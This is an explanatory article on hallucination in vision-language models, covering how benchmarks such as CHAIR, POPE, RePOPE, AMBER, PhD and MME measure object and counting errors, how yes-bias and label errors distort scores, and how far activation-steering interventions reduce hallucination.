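# Hallucination in vision-language models: how it is measured, why counting questions are prone to it, and how far activation interventions reduce it

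## What hallucination means in a vision-language model, and what an activation intervention is

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text as input and produces text. Some papers call these models LVLMs or MLLMs. People use them to caption photographs, read charts and medical scans, and answer questions about what a picture contains. Hallucination usually means output that contradicts the image.

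A vision-language model is shown a photograph of a living room with two dogs on a sofa, a bookshelf and no lamp. It answers "yes" when asked whether there is a lamp, and "three" when asked how many dogs there are. When asked to describe the picture, it mentions two dogs on a sofa beside a coffee table with a vase of flowers, but the room has no table or vase. All three answers are hallucinations, but the description is harder to score. A script can check the "yes" and the "three" against a list of what the photograph contains, while the description also needs a rule for picking out the objects it mentions. Unlike the dog question, the lamp question can be answered correctly half the time by choosing yes or no at random.

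### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs that researchers study have a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, a language model, which continues text, and a small connector between them. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, appears throughout the intervention literature and is the easiest to follow. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps. The system crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. The encoder computes one vector for each patch, and the connector maps each of these to the length that the language model uses for word vectors. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens, and the system places all 576 before the vectors for the words in the question.

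*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the first LLaVA, whose connector was a single matrix. Newer designs keep the three modules but change the details. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model family whose connector compresses each 2×2 block of visual features into one token, with the number of tokens varying by image. The system also feeds features from several encoder layers into matching layers of the language model. The basic arrangement has lasted, though. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL also enter the language model's context like the vector of any other token.

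The language model is a stack of layers. At each token position it holds a vector, the activation or hidden state h, and each layer l adds to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output comes from a set of attention heads working in parallel. Each head compares a position with the positions before it, assigns them weights, and copies a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. Information from an image patch can reach the end of the question this way. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities. If "Yes" gets 0.6 and "No" gets 0.3, the model will normally output "Yes". The model generates a longer answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes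 part of the input for the next. A caption that already contains "sofa" may therefore make "coffee table" more probable, whatever the photograph shows.

A language prior is a model's tendency to give the answer that is usual in text or training data, regardless of the image. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the language model makes up more than 95% of the parameters. Neo and colleagues ran into a related problem when they covered objects with noise to prepare their data. The model could sometimes still name the objects from their surroundings, so the team had to discard those images.

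### Wrong objects and wrong numbers

Object hallucination means asserting that the image contains an object, such as a lamp or a vase, that is not there. Count hallucination means stating a number of objects that the image contradicts, or accepting such a number from the user, as when a user asks what the *three* dogs are doing in an image of two and the model goes along with it. For stated numbers, *Quantity Matters* (2024) formally defines a number hallucination as an answer of n′, in any format, when the image shows n objects of some kind and n′ ≠ n.

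Papers classify this error differently. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) groups the number of objects with their type, as basic information about objects, whereas *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists number as an attribute, along with colour and size. The classification matters because a paper that reports less "object hallucination" may not have included any counting questions.

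The formal definition also doesn't specify what causes a hallucination. If the dogs lie in a tangle, the image is small, and nothing in the visual tokens distinguishes two dogs from three, the miscount is a failure of perception, and adjusting the later layers can't restore the missing information. In other cases, the visual tokens contain the right information but the model's answer contradicts it. The standard example is a photograph of a dog altered to have five legs. The visual tokens may represent the fifth leg, but the model still answers "four" because dogs normally have four. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines counting hallucination as a failure to enumerate *detected* objects, which assumes the objects were detected correctly.

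Benchmarks usually cannot distinguish the two because they score only the final answer. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) criticizes earlier work on hallucination for this, and Hong and Quan (2026) add in *To See or To Please* that aggregate accuracy does not separate answers based on the image from lucky guesses.

Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, tried to separate them by asking the model to draw a box around every instance of the object as well as give an answer. They class a wrong answer as seen but not used if the number of boxes matches the true count, and as a see error if the boxes are wrong too. On 332 counting questions about altered images, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 4.2% correctly and InternVL3.5-8B 7.8%. The two models are about equally inaccurate, but the boxes suggest that they fail differently. For Qwen, 69.3% of the questions were see errors and 26.5% were seen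 but not used, compared with 88.6% and 3.6% for InternVL. InternVL's few correct answers also look doubtful, since its boxes were wrong in most of those cases.

These shares probably overstate blindness, because a model that is poor at drawing boxes will seem to see less than it does. On V\*, a test of small objects in large images, InternVL's boxes were right for only 0.5% of the questions, yet it answered 52.9% correctly. Not all of those correct answers came from seeing the objects, since it got 35.1% with no image. The shares also depend on image resolution. Ding and colleagues capped each image at 256 visual tokens for the figures above, and with a higher cap, the share of questions on which Qwen's boxes matched the count rose from 28.6% to 43.7%.

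Evidence from inside the models leans the other way. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs of 7 to 72 billion parameters on pictures such as a blue banana. Probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from activations, recovered the visual attribute from early layers almost equally well whether the model favoured "blue" or "yellow". The paper concludes that VLMs already see well and fail when they act on what they see. That may be true of colour but not of counting, because a patch or two is enough to establish blue, while a count requires the model to keep objects apart and add them up. A probe can also read a property that the model doesn't use, as Hong and Quan caution about their own probes.

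### Four ways to change an activation

An activation intervention is any change to a model's activations while it runs, without retraining its weights. The researcher picks a layer and one or more token positions, alters the vectors there, and runs the remaining layers on the altered values. This is reasonable to try if many hallucinations occur because the model fails to use information it already has.

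A direction v is a vector with as many entries as the activation h. It represents some property, here a push towards answering yes, and is scaled to length one. The simplest intervention adds a·v to h, giving h + a·v, where the number a sets the strength and a negative a pushes away from yes. A fixed v added in this way is called a steering vector, and it usually comes from comparing activations on contrasting examples. Projecting the direction out gives h − (h·v)v instead, where the dot product h·v measures how much of v there is in h. Scaling and ablation act on a component, such as one attention head, whose output c is one of the terms that add up to h. Scaling replaces c with s·c, so s = 0 removes the head's output, s = 1 leaves it unchanged and s = 2 doubles it. Ablation removes the head's contribution, often by replacing c with its average over many inputs.

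Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The reading is then h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Suppose the model answers yes to the lamp question whenever the reading exceeds 1.5. Suppose also that one head contributed c = (1, 0) to h, and that its average output is (0, 0.1).

| Intervention | New activation | Reading along v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
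| None | (2, 1) | 2.0 | yes |
| Add the direction, a = −1 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.0 | no |
| Project the direction out | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | no |
| Scale the head, s = 0.5 | (1.5, 1) | 1.7 | yes |
| Ablate the head | (1, 1.1) | 1.48 | no |

The first photograph has no lamp, so three of the four interventions correct the answer. If a second photograph does contain a lamp and has a reading of 2.4, adding the direction with a = −1 lowers the reading to 1.4 and changes a correct yes to a wrong no. Projection is worse in one respect, because it sets the reading to 0 for both photographs and so removes any difference between them along v. A fall in false yeses is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless we also know how many correct yeses were lost.

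Published methods use all of these operations. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and Zou, 2025) adds directions at every layer of both the vision encoder and the language model, while *Nullu* (2024) uses projection to reduce object hallucination. Neo and colleagues used ablation to find out where a model stores information about an object, rather than to reduce hallucination. They replaced selected visual tokens with an average taken over 50,000 images instead of zeros, because the average keeps the vectors at a normal size. When they replaced the tokens covering an object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576, LLaVA-1.5 no longer mentioned 72% of the objects it had previously named in its descriptions, and 51% of its correct yes answers changed.

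Where an intervention is applied matters as much as which operation it uses. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied activations from a run on an ordinary picture (the yellow banana) into a run on the altered one. Copying them at only the last token position switched 0 to 1% of the outputs to the usual colour, compared with 60 to 84% when they were copied at all positions. So the information is spread across many image tokens, and a method that edits only the last token position may miss it. Still, their own steering in early layers improved agreement with the image by at most 3.8%, and some set-ups made performance worse.

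All four operations require access to the model's weights, because someone has to run the network and change its vectors partway through. A commercial interface that accepts an image and returns text provides no way to add a·v. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, lists activation edits as needing hooks into the network, whereas methods that search for evidence or revise a finished draft can work through a text interface. Researchers outside the companies that own closed models therefore test on open ones, most of them fairly small. An edit's effect on LLaVA-1.5 is weak evidence of its effect on a much larger or newer model.

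### Choosing the settings and testing them

Researchers choose v, the layers, the token positions and the strength using a set of examples called the calibration set. Liu and colleagues computed their directions from 80 examples with photographs from COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday scenes, and then searched over ten strengths for the vision encoder and ten for the language model. That makes a hundred combinations, and trying more combinations makes it more likely that one looks good on the calibration set by luck.

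In a second, unrelated sense, calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives 90% probability to each of 100 answers and 90 turn out right, it is well calibrated on those questions; if only 70 are right, it is overconfident. An intervention with carefully chosen settings can still leave a model badly calibrated in this sense, for example by raising its confidence in every "no" to 99%.

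Suppose a team has 1,000 yes/no questions from one dataset. It chooses the strength a on 200 of them and runs the finished intervention on the other 800, where errors fall from 160 to 80. This held-out test shows that the gain was not specific to the 200 questions used to choose a. To find out whether the intervention helps with anything else, the team needs a transfer test. It takes 800 counting questions from a different dataset, keeps v, the layers and a unchanged, and finds that errors fall from 240 to 232. If the team had chosen a new a for the counting questions, this would no longer be a transfer test. Huang likewise calls for researchers to test whether steering methods transfer to a new topic or model separately from how well they fit the calibration data.

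In practice the boundary can be unclear. Liu and colleagues kept their directions fixed across three benchmarks. But two of these, POPE (yes/no questions about objects) and CHAIR (a score for invented objects in captions), used COCO photographs, as did the calibration examples, so they tested the directions on new tasks with the same kind of image.

The size of a gain depends on whether it is expressed in percentage points or as a relative reduction. In the invented example, the error rate on the held-out questions fell from 20% to 10%, which is 10 percentage points or a relative reduction of 50%. On the counting questions it fell from 30% to 29%, which is 1 point or about 3%. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues report that the share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 51.0% to 35.8%, which is 15.2 points or 30%. Their POPE accuracy rose by 6.7 points, from 79.8% to 86.5%,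 so the error rate fell from 20.2% to 13.5%, a relative reduction of 33%. Relative figures can mislead most when the starting rate is low. A fall from 2% to 1% is a 50% reduction, but on 200 questions it means two fewer wrong answers.

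## POPE: asking whether an object is in the image

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) is a set of questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are not there. It dates from 2023 and has become a standard test of object hallucination. Before POPE, researchers mostly had a model write a caption and then checked the objects it mentioned with CHAIR, a measure still in use.

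### CHAIR and its weaknesses

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. A script splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to match the words to the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels. "Player" becomes "person", for example, and "hot dog" does not count as a dog. The script then looks for each object in a reference list for that image, which combines COCO's object labels with captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Neither source is enough alone. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, and people leave many objects out of their captions. The measure comes in two versions:

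CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Suppose a caption mentions dogs, a sofa, a table and a vase, but the photograph shows only the dogs and the sofa. Two of the four objects are invented, so CHAIRi is 50% for this caption, and CHAIRs counts it as one hallucinated caption. CHAIR cannot detect count hallucinations. If the caption says "three dogs" and there are two, the scores stay the same because the script reduces both to "dog".

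Rohrbach and colleagues found that the captioning models of 2018 invented an object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions, and that the usual caption scores could hide the problem. Training a model called TopDown directly on CIDEr, a score for similarity to human captions, raised its CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 but also raised the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

Five years later, Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran CHAIR on five VLMs with two prompts that mean nearly the same thing. When the prompt asked for "a short caption", 32.7% of LLaVA's captions contained an invented object, compared with 62.7% when it asked for "a brief description". The descriptions were longer, averaging 91 words against 64. Changing the prompt also reversed the order of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT by CHAIRi, with LLaVA slightly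 better on the first prompt and slightly worse on the second. InstructBLIP had the best scores by a wide margin, but it wrote only about eight words per caption, and a model can lower its CHAIR score by writing less. Li and colleagues also worried that the hand-written matching rules would make errors on the freer text of VLMs.

### How POPE chooses its questions

Yes/no questions avoid most of this, since a script only has to find "yes" or "no" in the answer and caption length no longer matters. For the main version of POPE, Li and colleagues took 500 COCO photographs, each with at least three labelled objects, and wrote six questions for each photograph, three about labelled objects and three about objects not in the labels. That gives 3,000 questions, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no.

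The three such sets share the same photographs and yes-questions and differ only in how the absent objects are chosen. The random set draws them at random from the COCO classes missing from the image, so the question about a living room might be about a giraffe. The popular set uses the most common objects in the whole dataset that the image lacks, such as a person or a car. The adversarial set uses the absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the picture, so a photograph of a sofa may be paired with a question about a television.

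Li and colleagues chose these sets after looking at which objects the models invented in captions. In four of the models, 42% to 55% of the invented objects, averaged over images, were among the ten most common in COCO. The harder sets produced more errors. The published accuracy and recall imply that InstructBLIP wrongly said yes to 16% of the absent objects in the random set, 31% in the popular set and 45% in the adversarial one. All three sets use the same photographs, so a POPE score is hard to interpret unless the author says which set it comes from.

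Later papers often use a larger version of POPE. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) describes it as 27,000 questions about photographs from COCO and two other collections, A-OKVQA and GQA. None of the questions is about how many objects there are.

### The scores, and what a change of threshold does to them

Papers usually report five figures for POPE:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.
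- Precision is the share of the model's yeses that are correct.
- Recall is the share of present objects to which the model says yes.
- F1 combines the last two, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Li and colleagues made it their main score.
- The yes-rate is the share of all questions to which the model says yes. On a balanced set, it should be 50%.

If a model says yes to 95% of present objects and 20% of absent ones, then on 3,000 balanced questions it gives 1,425 correct yeses, 300 false yeses and 1,200 correct noes. Its accuracy is 2,625/3,000 = 87.5%, and its yes-rate is 1,725/3,000 = 57.5%. The model leans towards yes, and it would be useful to know how much of its error comes from this bias and how much from failing to tell present objects from absent ones.

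Signal-detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates the two. It assumes that each question produces some amount of evidence that the object is there, and that the model says yes when this amount exceeds a threshold. In the equal-variance normal version, the evidence for absent objects follows a bell curve, and the evidence for present objects follows another of the same width, further to the right. The distance between the two curves is the sensitivity, d′. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is the criterion, c. With H for the share of present objects that get a yes, FA for the share of absent objects that get one, and z for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

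d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

Here z(0.95) = 1.645 and z(0.20) = −0.842, so d′ = 2.487 and c = −0.40. The negative c means that the model answers yes too readily. If only the threshold moves, to the midpoint between the curves, then c = 0 and each curve's centre is d′/2 = 1.243 from the threshold. The normal distribution function at 1.243 is 0.893, so the model would answer yes for 89.3% of the present objects and 10.7% of the absent ones, giving an accuracy of 89.3%.

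| | Original threshold | Neutral threshold | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct yeses (of 1,500) | 1,425 | 1,340 | 1,500 |
| False yeses (of 1,500) | 300 | 160 | 1,500 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 89.3% | 50.0% |
| Precision | 82.6% | 89.3% | 50.0% |
| Recall | 95.0% | 89.3% | 100% |
| F1 | 88.4% | 89.3% | 66.7% |
| Yes-rate | 57.5% | 50.0% | 100% |

d′ is unchanged, so the model is no better at telling a room with a lamp from a room without one, even though accuracy, precision and F1 all improve. False yeses fall by 47%, which a paper could report as nearly halving hallucination, but the model also loses 85 correct yeses. These figures are only illustrative, since real models need not fit two bell curves of equal width, but the basic problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of steering in a VLM that assesses damaged buildings, describes the same problem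 in the other direction. If many of the buildings in a test are dangerous, a model that becomes readier to say "dangerous" can score higher without getting better at telling dangerous buildings from safe ones.

Contrastive decoding is a family of methods for reducing hallucination. It compares the model's scores for the next word given the real image with its scores given a distorted one, and lowers the scores of words that remain likely without good visual evidence. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), Yin, Si and Wang attribute its gains on POPE largely to a crude shift of the answers in one direction, and to a side effect that makes the model always pick its most probable word instead of drawing one at random. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reports that replacing the contrastive adjustment with random noise left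 benchmark scores unchanged or better.

### Models that say yes to almost everything

Several early VLMs came close to the behavior in the last column of the table. On the popular set, MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question, which gave it an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.67%. LLaVA answered yes to 99.1% of the adversarial questions and got 50.8% right. A model can therefore get an F1 in the high sixties without using the image.

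This also weakens one argument for POPE, that its scores depend less on prompt wording than CHAIR's do. Li and colleagues tried four wordings of the question on LLaVA, and F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, against 3.22 for CHAIR across four caption prompts. But the four F1 scores lay between 66.67 and 68.65, about what a model gets if it says yes to nearly everything, and such a model would look stable under any wording.

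A model with a strong yes-bias can still get information from an image. On A-OKVQA photographs, LLaVA scored lower than MiniGPT-4 on POPE (66.6 against 72.5) but higher on ordinary questions about the images (50.5 against 38.7). Li and colleagues suggest that LLaVA benefited from training on complex visual questions.

In a small, informal experiment from July 2026, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to "Is there a lamp in this image?" for all 39 photographs without a lamp. It also said yes in all 39 cases where the object it was asked about was present, so its answers did not distinguish present objects from absent ones. The model was then asked questions of the form "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?" about the same photographs, with the options in both orders. It chose correctly 38 times out of 39 in one order and 37 out of 39 in the other. Its activations also distinguished the objects.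 In a ranking of the 32,000 entries in its vocabulary, read from the image positions, the names of objects in the picture had a median rank of 16, while "lamp" had a rank of 111.

The experiment covered one model, 13 object categories and 39 images, with the question placed before the image. Its result is more extreme than LLaVA-1.5's usual behaviour. Chen and colleagues report that the same model reached 84.7% accuracy on the random set of the larger POPE, which it could not have done by always answering yes. Some of the improvement comes from changing the question to a two-way choice, which needs no threshold because the model only has to find more evidence for the dog than for the lamp. If the evidence for the two objects is independent, the model in the worked example would get about 96% of such choices right, with the same d′ that gave 87.5% on yes/no questions. Still, a model that answers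 yes every time and then picks the right object 75 times out of 78 clearly has information that its yes/no answers don't reflect.

POPE's yes-rate gives a first indication of this kind of bias. *HallusionBench* (2023), another benchmark, adds the share of wrong answers that are "yes", which should be near one half. In the worked example, this share is 300 out of 375, or 80%, and it falls to 50% at the neutral threshold.

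### Wrong labels, and what they did to the rankings

POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, and some of these are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on yes, no or ambiguous for each question. They found that 9.3% of the questions POPE marks yes had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For questions marked no, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. The wrong yes answers came from labels such as motorcycle for a scooter, broccoli for parsley, and laptop for a mouse and keyboard. Most of the wrong no answers involved objects that are very hard to see, such as a sliver of carrot in a coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

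Because most of the wrong labels say "yes" where the answer should be "no", POPE favors models that say yes readily. A model is marked wrong for correctly saying there is no motorcycle and marked right for mistaking the scooter for one. RePOPE corrects the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions, leaving 2,774 questions in the random set, 2,727 in the popular set and 2,684 in the adversarial set.

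Correcting the labels considerably changed the ranking of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. By F1 averaged over the three sets, InternVL2.5-26B fell from 1st place to 10th and InternVL2.5-8B from 4th to 12th, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from 12th to 2nd and the small PaliGemma2-3B from 14th to 4th. The models that rose were mostly ones that tended to answer yes less often. InternVL2.5-78B had answered yes to 43.7% of the original questions, compared with 54.0% for InternVL2.5-26B, and many of the objects that the 78B model had seemed to miss were not in the images. In the random set, the number of false yeses roughly doubled for most models after the correction.

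Even the corrected ranking partly reflects the models' thresholds for answering yes. Under the formulas above, the average RePOPE counts give a d′ of about 3.4 for InternVL2.5-26B and 3.3 for InternVL2.5-78B, so the two discriminate about equally well. Their criteria are −0.6 and +0.1, respectively. The 26B model ranks 10th and the 78B model 2nd mainly because the 26B model answers yes more readily.

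### Whether POPE still separates current models

The five models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023 ranged from 50% to 89% accuracy on the random set. More recent open models score much closer together. *SHIELD* (2025) reports that three generations of unmodified Qwen models reached 85.3% (Qwen2-VL-7B), 85.6% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and 86.2% (Qwen3-VL-8B) on the adversarial set. With 3,000 questions, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.2 points either way, so the test doesn't clearly separate these models. In *SpecLook*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report 92.1%, 89.1% and 87.6% on the random, popular and adversarial sets for Qwen3-VL-2B, which is a quarter of the size of Qwen3-VL-8B. For DeepEyes-7B, a larger model that can zoom into images, they report 89.5%, 88.3% and 87.3% without zooming.

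The labels leave little room for improvement on these scores. On the adversarial set, a model that sees every object perfectly would still be marked wrong on 9.3% of the yes-questions and 2.2% of the no-questions because their labels are wrong, which caps its accuracy at about 94%. If it also disagreed with the label on half of the ambiguous questions, it would score about 89%. The Qwen and DeepEyes scores are within a few points of that, and a further gain on the original labels could come from matching COCO's mistakes.

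POPE can still detect a large change in how a model answers. When DeepEyes-7B uses its zoom tool, its accuracy rises to 92.1% on the random set but falls to 81.8% on the adversarial one. Ding and Zhang note that a zoomed view tends to make models report absent objects, which would fit this pattern. The corrected labels in RePOPE also help, and the average accuracy of the 17 models tested on it ranged from 88.2% to 94.9%. But many of them answered correctly for over 90% of both present and absent objects, so Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding a harder test, DASH-B. It comes from *DASH* (2025), a method that automatically searches a very large collection of web images for real photographs that make VLMs report an absent object.

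### AMBER: attributes, relations and some questions about number

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a broader benchmark of 1,004 images, taken from COCO's unlabelled test set and the photograph site Unsplash to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. People labelled the images by hand with 337 kinds of object, compared with COCO's 80. AMBER has a captioning task, scored with CHAIR and the share of labelled objects that the caption mentions. It also has 14,216 yes/no questions of three types.

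The 4,924 existence questions are like POPE's, except that they are all about absent objects, so a model that always answered no would get every one right. Another 7,628 questions are about attributes and 1,664 are about relations, though the only relation tested is whether two objects are in direct contact.

AMBER's attribute questions cover the state of an object (such as its colour or shape), what a person or animal is doing, and how many of something there are, as in "Are there three dogs in this image?" For number questions, the model only has to accept or reject a number, not produce one. A paper that reports a single score for all attribute questions, or for the whole benchmark, therefore doesn't show whether the model got better at the number questions.

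AMBER's F1 is also not comparable with POPE's, because Wang and colleagues calculate precision and recall for the no-answers. Recall is therefore the share of questions whose correct answer is no that the model answers correctly. A model that always says yes gets an F1 of 66.7% on POPE and zero on AMBER. mPLUG-Owl, which is strongly biased towards yes, scored 18.9% on AMBER. In Wang and colleagues' results, LLaVA-1.5 also leaned towards yes, with false yeses making up 24.5% of its answers and false noes 3.5%, while GPT-4V leaned towards no, with 4.7% false yeses and 15.0% false noes.

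GPT-4V answered 88.4% of the number questions correctly, and LLaVA-1.5 answered 75.4% correctly. LLaVA-1.5 did much worse when the question stated a wrong number than when it stated the right one. It rejected the wrong number in only 59.1% of cases and accepted it otherwise.

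## PhD, MME and CountBench: asking how many objects there are

AMBER's number questions only ask a model to accept or reject a number. PhD and the count subset of MME, two other benchmarks in the hallucination literature, use the same format. TallyQA and CountBench instead ask "how many?" and score the number in the answer. The same model can score much higher in one format than in the other.

### PhD and its four modes

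*PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) builds on TDIUC, an older collection of questions and answers about COCO photographs. If the recorded answer is two bowls, PhD includes the question "Are there 2 bowls in the image?" and the same question with a wrong number. To choose wrong answers that would mislead a model, the team used CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, and took the candidate that best matched the photograph, with small adjustments for each type of question. People then inspected the results. Each yes-question has a matching no-question, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The counting questions cover a narrow range of numbers, with only ten different wrong answers in total.

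The full PhD benchmark has 102,564 questions about objects, attributes, sentiment, positions and counting, based on 14,648 photographs and 750 AI-generated images. Every question about a photograph appears in three modes: alone, after a caption that includes a plausible but unreliable sentence, and after text that contradicts the image. Each of these modes has 5,688 counting questions. The fourth mode uses the AI-generated images, which are meant to defy common sense. Liu and colleagues list 62 counting items there, but their totals add up only if each item is a pair of questions, one answered yes and one answered no. That makes 124 counting questions in the fourth mode and 17,188 in all.

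Later papers use different portions of the benchmark. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2024) uses 35,033 samples, while GroundCount, discussed below, describes the benchmark as 33,688 questions about 16,844 images. The 33,688 questions make up a single photograph mode, and 16,844 is the number of yes-questions in that mode. A "PhD score" therefore means little unless the paper names the mode and the type of question.

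Liu and colleagues chose COCO partly because models have probably trained on its photographs, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a hallucination than a failure to recognise the objects. This argument is weak for counting questions, because a model may have seen a photograph many times in training and still be unable to separate four overlapping bowls. The same paper lists a lack of visual detail as one cause of counting errors.

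Their main score is the PhD Index, the harmonic mean of the share of yes-questions and the share of no-questions that a model answers correctly. With R(yes) and R(no) for the two shares,

PhD Index = 2 × R(yes) × R(no) / (R(yes) + R(no))

A model that always says yes gets R(no) = 0 and an index of 0. A model that says yes at random with probability p gets 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. The early open models did badly. Qwen-VL, the best of the ten, had an overall index of 0.488, about the same as random guessing at p = 0.5, and LLaVA-1.5 had 0.265. GPT-4o reached 0.812 on a random sample of 2,000 questions. On counting alone, Qwen-VL's index fell from 0.611 without added text to 0.332 with the plausible sentence and 0.174 with the contradictory text.

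The index depends heavily on how often a model answers "yes". Across the models, the rank correlation between the two was −0.99. The open models answered "yes" to 69% of the questions on average, so an intervention that only made them answer "no" more often could raise the index considerably.

### MME and the weight of one answer

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MME*, built a general benchmark with 14 subtasks, one of which is counting. They wrote all the questions by hand to reduce the risk that models had trained on them. Each image has one question with the answer yes and one with the answer no. The score adds two percentages:

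MME score = accuracy + accuracy+

Accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly, and accuracy+ is the percentage of images for which both answers are correct. A subtask's score is the sum of the two, with a maximum of 200 according to MME's website. Random guessing scores 50 + 25 = 75 on average, while a model that always says yes scores 50 + 0 = 50. Scoring the questions in pairs therefore penalises a bias towards yes more than accuracy alone does.

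MME's counting subset is tiny. Its published scores are all multiples of 1.67, which fits 60 questions about 30 images. Each correct answer then adds 100/60 = 1.67 points in accuracy, and each image with both answers correct adds another 100/30 = 3.33 in accuracy+. Correcting one answer therefore raises the score by 1.67 if the other answer about the same image is still wrong, and by 5 if it is already right.

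In the 2023 results, Muffin ranked first on the count task with 163.33, followed by MMICL, GPT-4V and SPHINX at 160.00 and XComposer-VL at 158.33. One more correct answer could account for the five-point gap between fifth place and first. Likewise, an intervention that raises the MME count score from 155 to 160 may have corrected only one answer.

### Answers in the form of a number

*TallyQA* (2018) uses questions that ask directly for the number of objects. Its test set has 22,991 simple questions, such as "How many dogs?", and a separate part for complex questions, which require more than naming a kind of object. Because earlier datasets contained few complex questions, the project collected 19,500 new ones through Amazon Mechanical Turk and rejected obviously simple submissions. The correct answer to some complex questions is zero, so a model that always counts at least one object will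 get those wrong.

CountBench is much smaller, and its reported size varies slightly between papers. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) lists 488 samples, while the percentages in *Counting Circuits* (2026) for CountBenchQA, the question-answering version, are consistent with 491. The usual score is exact match, the share of questions the model answers with exactly the right number.

When a model can answer with any number, the chance baseline depends on the mix of counts in the test, because a model that ignores the image does best by always giving the most common count. If a set has equal numbers of images with 2 to 10 objects, always answering "6" is exactly right 11% of the time. It is off by 2.2 objects on average, which may not look bad in a table of results.

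Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the distance between each answer and the true count. Within-one accuracy, which some papers call off-by-one accuracy, accepts an answer that misses by at most one. Here are invented answers from two models to the same ten questions:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
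| Model A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 11 |

Model A gets seven answers exactly right, but its other three miss by 3, 4 and 6. Its exact match is 70%, its within-one accuracy is also 70%, and its MAE is 13/10 = 1.3. Model B gets only four exactly right and misses the other six by one, for an exact match of 40%, a within-one accuracy of 100% and an MAE of 0.6. A is better by exact match, and B by the other two measures. If B had answered 30 instead of 11 to the last question, its MAE would be 2.3, which is worse than A's. Its exact match would still be 40%, and its within-one accuracy would be 90%, still higher than A's.

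Exact match and MAE can rank real models differently too. On HoloCount's images of densely packed symbols, Qwen3-VL-32B got 3% exactly right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got none, yet Gemini had the slightly lower MAE, 32.56 against 32.94. Qwen was within 10% of the true count in 32% of cases, and Gemini in 15%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on CountBenchQA, *Counting Circuits* reports that 42.2% of answers were exactly right and 59.7% were within one of the true count, with an MAE of 1.38. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much newer open model of similar size, got 88.0% exactly right.

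Yes/no accuracy tends to be higher than exact match because a model can miscount and still answer some questions correctly. Suppose a model counts the objects and says yes only if its count matches the number in the question. If it counts 11 objects when there are 12, it wrongly rejects "12" but correctly rejects "8". The model still gets one of the two questions right after a miscount, unless its count equals the wrong number in the question. A model with 40% exact match would then score about 70% on balanced yes/no questions. Its accuracy+ on MME would be 40%, because only a correct count gets both questions right.

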